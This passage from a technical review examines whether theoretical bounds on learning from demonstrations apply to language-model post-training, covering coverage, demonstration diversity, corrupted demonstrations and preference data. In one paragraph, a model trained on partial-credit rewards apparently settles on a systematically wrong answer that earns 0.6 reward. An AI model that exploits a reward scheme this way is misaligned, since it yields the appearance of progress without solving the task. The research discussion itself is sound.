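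When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are already known, so demonstrations cannot reduce uncertainty about where actions lead, as they do in BRIDGE. They can only make good responses easier to find. When users or programs act between the model's turns, demonstrations also reduce uncertainty about transitions. For this reason, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) restricts its analysis to single responses with checkable answers.

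Known transitions also remove a condition that text could never meet. BRIDGE's regret bound contains the term √(T/(n·γ_min)), where n is the number of demonstrations, T is the number of comparisons, and γ_min is the probability of the rarest state-action pair the expert visits. In text, the state is everything written so far, so γ_min is at most the probability of the expert's rarest complete response.

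If an answer has 100 tokens and the expert chooses between two equally likely wordings at each one, γ_min is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With a million comparisons, the term drops below the trivial bound of T only after about 10²⁴ demonstrations. More predictable text makes this worse. If the expert's usual choice has a probability of 0.999 at 95 tokens and 0.8 at the other five, the most likely answer has a probability of 30%, but the rarest has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸⁹.

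The term comes from estimating transitions, so it disappears for a single response. In a conversation, the transitions are unknown and γ_min is tiny, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### Counting states and features

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for text. The imitation bound of Foster and colleagues depends instead on log|Π|, where Π is the set of candidate policies. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, log|Π| is about 11 billion, so the bound gives no information until there are more than 11 billion demonstrations, and InstructGPT used about 10,000. A fairer count would include only the models that a short fine-tuning run can reach from the pretrained one, but this number is hard to calculate.

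The assumption of linear rewards partly matches practice. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a linear predictor on top of its last layer (*Generative Reward Models*, 2024). However, training usually changes the layers underneath as well, so the features are not fixed. There are also many features, with 4,096 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The bound for XPO grows like d²/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the error, so at an error of 0.05 it is about 7 billion graded responses. InstructGPT's comparisons covered only 33,000 prompts.

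The assumption of a simple reward also affects which method has the best theoretical guarantee. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares guarantees for three ways to learn from users' corrections to a model's text. Learning a reward first has the best guarantee when the reward is simple, such as a linear function of a few features, and the data cover good policies but not the comparisons that DPO needs. Imitating the corrected text is better when the starting model is already close to the target. The argument for learning a reward first is weaker if real preferences don't fit such a simple reward.

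### Experts the judge would not choose

BRIDGE assumes that the demonstrator is optimal by the judge's standard. In Chang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, GPT-4 judged the best trained model's summary better than the human-written one 70% of the time. If the human summaries had been optimal by GPT-4's standard, no model could have won more than half of the comparisons, so the assumption did not hold there.

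Demonstrations and rewards for language models often come from unrelated sources. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) used demonstrations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and rewards from a separate model of human preferences. Imitating Gemini lowered the average chat score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained for chat, from 23.1 to 21.1. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.2. This mismatch would be serious for BRIDGE, which can permanently rule out the best policy, but a fine-tuned language model rules out very little, so later feedback can correct it.

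### A baseline that can already do part of the task

The bounds compare a learner that has demonstrations with one that explores from scratch. For a language model, the alternative to using demonstrations is to run reinforcement learning directly on the pretrained model, which is a much stronger baseline.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning at intermediate points. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this stage failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did as well in final accuracy on this task as fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem followed by reinforcement learning.

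Demonstrations did help when there were about 23 solutions per problem. Fine-tuning on all of them and then running reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy, but fine-tuning alone was best with 8 or 32 attempts. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning without demonstrations fell behind fine-tuning, but it caught up when Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. The value of demonstrations therefore depends on the model's pretraining data, which none of the bounds measures directly.

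### Narrower outputs after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove variety that later training needs. Setlur and colleagues saw this when fine-tuning on one solution per problem, and Malladi and colleagues designed the TailSFT filter to prevent it. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the success rate within 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning then slightly lowered that rate, whereas reinforcement learning without fine-tuning raised it. They suggest that a model that has already seen the solutions refines them instead of looking for others.

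As with TailSFT, the model that scores higher after fine-tuning can finish lower after reinforcement learning. In *SED-SFT* (2026), a fine-tuning loss that preserves variety averaged 42.3 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3 for the standard loss. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the variety-preserving loss scored 57.2 and the one trained with the standard loss scored 56.0. *PriFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DFT, a modified fine-tuning loss. DFT produced a stronger model than standard fine-tuning, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning, especially when scored over 16 attempts.

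### Adding and removing a behaviour

Clay and colleagues tested the role of coverage by changing how likely a model was to produce one target film quotation. They left one version of each model unchanged, fine-tuned a second on film quotations (a fifth of which were the target), and trained a third to avoid the target. They then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that contained the exact quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The table shows how often the first two versions produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

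| Model | Target added, before | After | Unchanged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

All four models trained to avoid the quotation started at 0.00% and stayed there. The largest unchanged model also failed completely, so its size did not make up for missing coverage.

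The theory predicts a delay at low probabilities, not permanent failure. At 0.48%, a model produces the quotation about once in 208 attempts, so the smaller unchanged models might have succeeded with longer training. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps before it began to improve rapidly.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 AIME competition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 128 test attempts.

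| Stage | Solution added | Unchanged | Solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After, reward for the right answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After, partial credit for steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

A starting probability of 3.9% led to only 10.2% here, whereas 3.5% led to almost perfect success on the quotation. Coverage therefore matters a great deal, but the starting probability alone does not predict the result.

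From the last row, Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model has almost no chance of producing. Their results show this only for behaviour that started with a small but measurable probability. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts, still failed when it received partial credit for similar text. In the mathematics task, the model trained to avoid the solution reached an average reward of about 0.6 without one correct answer. The reward scheme gives exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, which comes from forgetting to correct for a solution counted twice, so the model may have settled on that mistake. Designing the partial credit also required knowing how to solve the problem, which is most of what a demonstration provides.

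Imitation alone could have taught the model the quotation if every training example had included it. The experiment shows what reinforcement learning requires of its starting model, but not that reinforcement learning achieves more than imitation.

### Varied demonstrations and the case for carry-over

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, make the best case that the theory carries over to ordinary training. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed and changed only their variety. They used a simple program to classify the steps in each verified solution, then selected one set of solutions that took very different routes and another set that took similar ones. They trained one model on each set and put both models through the same reinforcement learning.

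On puzzles from environments that had not appeared in fine-tuning, OLMo3-7B trained on varied demonstrations solved 16.9 percentage points more within eight attempts than the comparison model. Across the whole test set, it solved 1,133 puzzles that the comparison model missed, and missed 53 that the comparison model solved. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in training. When a single model had written all the candidate solutions, choosing varied ones still added 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics benchmarks.

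The proposed mechanism is close to the coverage argument. GRPO learns nothing from the reward if all the responses to a prompt succeed or all fail. With success probability p and eight responses, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

A model with a 10% chance of solving each prompt gets a mixed group on 57% of prompts. A model that always solves a tenth of the prompts and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy but gets no mixed groups. Zhang and colleagues found mixed groups on 54.7% of prompts after varied demonstrations and on 46.9% after similar ones. That is a difference of only five prompts, because they used 64.

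The set of similar solutions was deliberately narrow, which exaggerates the contrast with ordinary practice. But on three public datasets, choosing varied solutions also gave higher average accuracy than random selection, both with one attempt and with eight.

### Demonstrations that leave out rare cases

Varied demonstrations help only with the behaviour they include. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach behaviour missing from the demonstrations. They gave incomplete simulated cases to a medically trained language model with four billion parameters. Before choosing an action, the model could ask about symptoms and test results, with a penalty of 0.03 per question. Because the simulator's probabilities were known, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best strategy exactly and use it to produce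 demonstrations.

The researchers kept only 30% of the high-risk demonstrations. The resulting model did well on average but badly on emergencies. It could still handle them, since at least one of its 12 attempts at each of the 14 high-risk test cases was close to optimal. The researchers then tried two forms of reinforcement learning, one that gave extra credit for informative questions and one that trained questioning and decision-making separately.

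| Model | Average value | Value on high-risk cases | High-risk cases with a near-optimal attempt | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 |
| Separate training phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 |

Neither method repaired the gap. Both avoided the worst outcomes more often but rarely reached the near-optimal behaviour that the starting model could still produce. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk demonstration, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no examples of that choice to reinforce.

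One reason may be that rare cases contribute little to the average. High-risk cases made up 7% of the test set, so raising their value from −0.285 to 0.092 adds 0.026 to the average, less than the 0.03 gained by asking one fewer question in every case. In a separate medication-refill task, reinforcement learning with the plain outcome reward raised the average value from 0.318 to 0.431 by asking fewer questions, but the value on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

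The evidence is limited to one training run per method, and Murphy and Saenz did not try the plain outcome reward in the repair experiment. Both methods also lowered the average value, so they failed to optimise even the objective used for testing. The bounds assume that optimisation succeeds, which good coverage did not ensure here.

### Eight wrong sums and the case against

The best case against carry-over comes from an experiment with incorrect demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions with inserted errors. They varied the type and position of the errors and the share of solutions affected, producing 361 versions. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

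Without reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution contained an error. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% in both cases. An even smaller set of demonstrations did better still:

| Demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight short additions with correct sums | 60.9% |
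| Eight short additions with wrong sums | 69.3% |

One of the wrong examples gives 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. Demonstrations like these are far from optimal, and eight are far too few for any of the theorems to apply. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of an answer from fine-tuning and discover the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

Coverage can explain part of this. Before any fine-tuning, the model solved 22% of the problems on a single attempt, and a correct answer in the wrong format may receive no reward. Eight examples that teach the format can therefore make rewarded responses much more likely, even if all their arithmetic is wrong. Bansal and colleagues' reward included credit for formatting, which may explain why they needed no demonstrations on similar problems.

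But the result is hard to reconcile with bounds in which more and better demonstrations steadily reduce the practice still needed. Thousands of correct solutions led to worse final performance than eight wrong sums, whereas in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the number of practice episodes, provided the expert is nearly optimal.

The eight-point gap between wrong sums and correct ones may be mostly variation between runs, since there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should teach the format better. Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, but nearly all of the 361 versions finished at about the same accuracy, so there was little variation to predict. They used one small model and fairly easy problems, where pretraining had already supplied most of the ability. The puzzles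 of Zhang and colleagues included difficulty levels beyond any in training, which may be why the content of the demonstrations mattered more there.

### How much evidence comes from preferences

All of these experiments on starting models used rewards that a program can check. There is much less evidence from preference feedback, and most of it relies on language models as judges.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which divided a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and stored comparisons. It included more than 1,000 training runs, each using up to 20,000 examples. The data came from people for summarisation and helpfulness, and from language models for instruction following and school mathematics.

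With fewer than 1,000 examples, it was best to use only demonstrations and skip preference training. With more examples, it was best to make most of them comparisons, but not all. Training on comparisons alone worked poorly, particularly in mathematics, where replacing 10% of 10,000 comparisons with demonstrations raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. The pretrained model often answered in a word or two, while the comparisons were between step-by-step solutions. DPO penalises departures from the starting model, so it did little to change the style of the answers until a few demonstrations had made step-by-step solutions likely. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why DPO was more stable after fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

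This agrees with the theory that offline methods need a reference model that covers the responses in the data. The results agree less well with the theory on the amount of data needed. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations, even though the larger set had 13,750 more demonstrations and 1,250 more comparisons. After the first thousand or so, more demonstrations did very little to reduce the number of comparisons needed.

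Bhaskar and colleagues tested online training with a reward model fitted to human preferences. They ran it with and without first fine-tuning on Gemini's responses to 6,000 prompts. The table shows average scores on three chat benchmarks for models that reason before they answer. (One benchmark's scale starts at −100, so the average can be negative.)

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
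|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28.7 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −20.8 | 18.8 | 29.0 | 34.7 |

Combining demonstrations with reward feedback was clearly better than imitation alone. Demonstrations added about 20 points to the final score for Llama but only 6 for Qwen, which scored higher than Llama without them. The reward model was the same throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether demonstrations reduce the number of human judgements needed. It also compares only one set of demonstrations with none.

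A few smaller studies vary how much fine-tuning comes before preference training. *From SFT to RL* (2026) found that DPO worked better after more passes over the demonstrations, but the task was detecting security flaws in code, where the right answer does not depend on taste. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learned to write sonnets, and DPO with 65 to 325 comparisons improved a text-similarity score of about 42 by at most 0.3. *MENLO* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to predict human ratings, and starting from the best fine-tuned model helped little or not at all.

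In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human judges preferred the model with both fine-tuning and DPO to the original model far more often than the reverse (45.8% against 12.7%). Its lead over the model with fine-tuning alone was statistically inconclusive. The study did not vary the demonstrations, and nobody seems to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' diversity experiment with human preferences as the reward.
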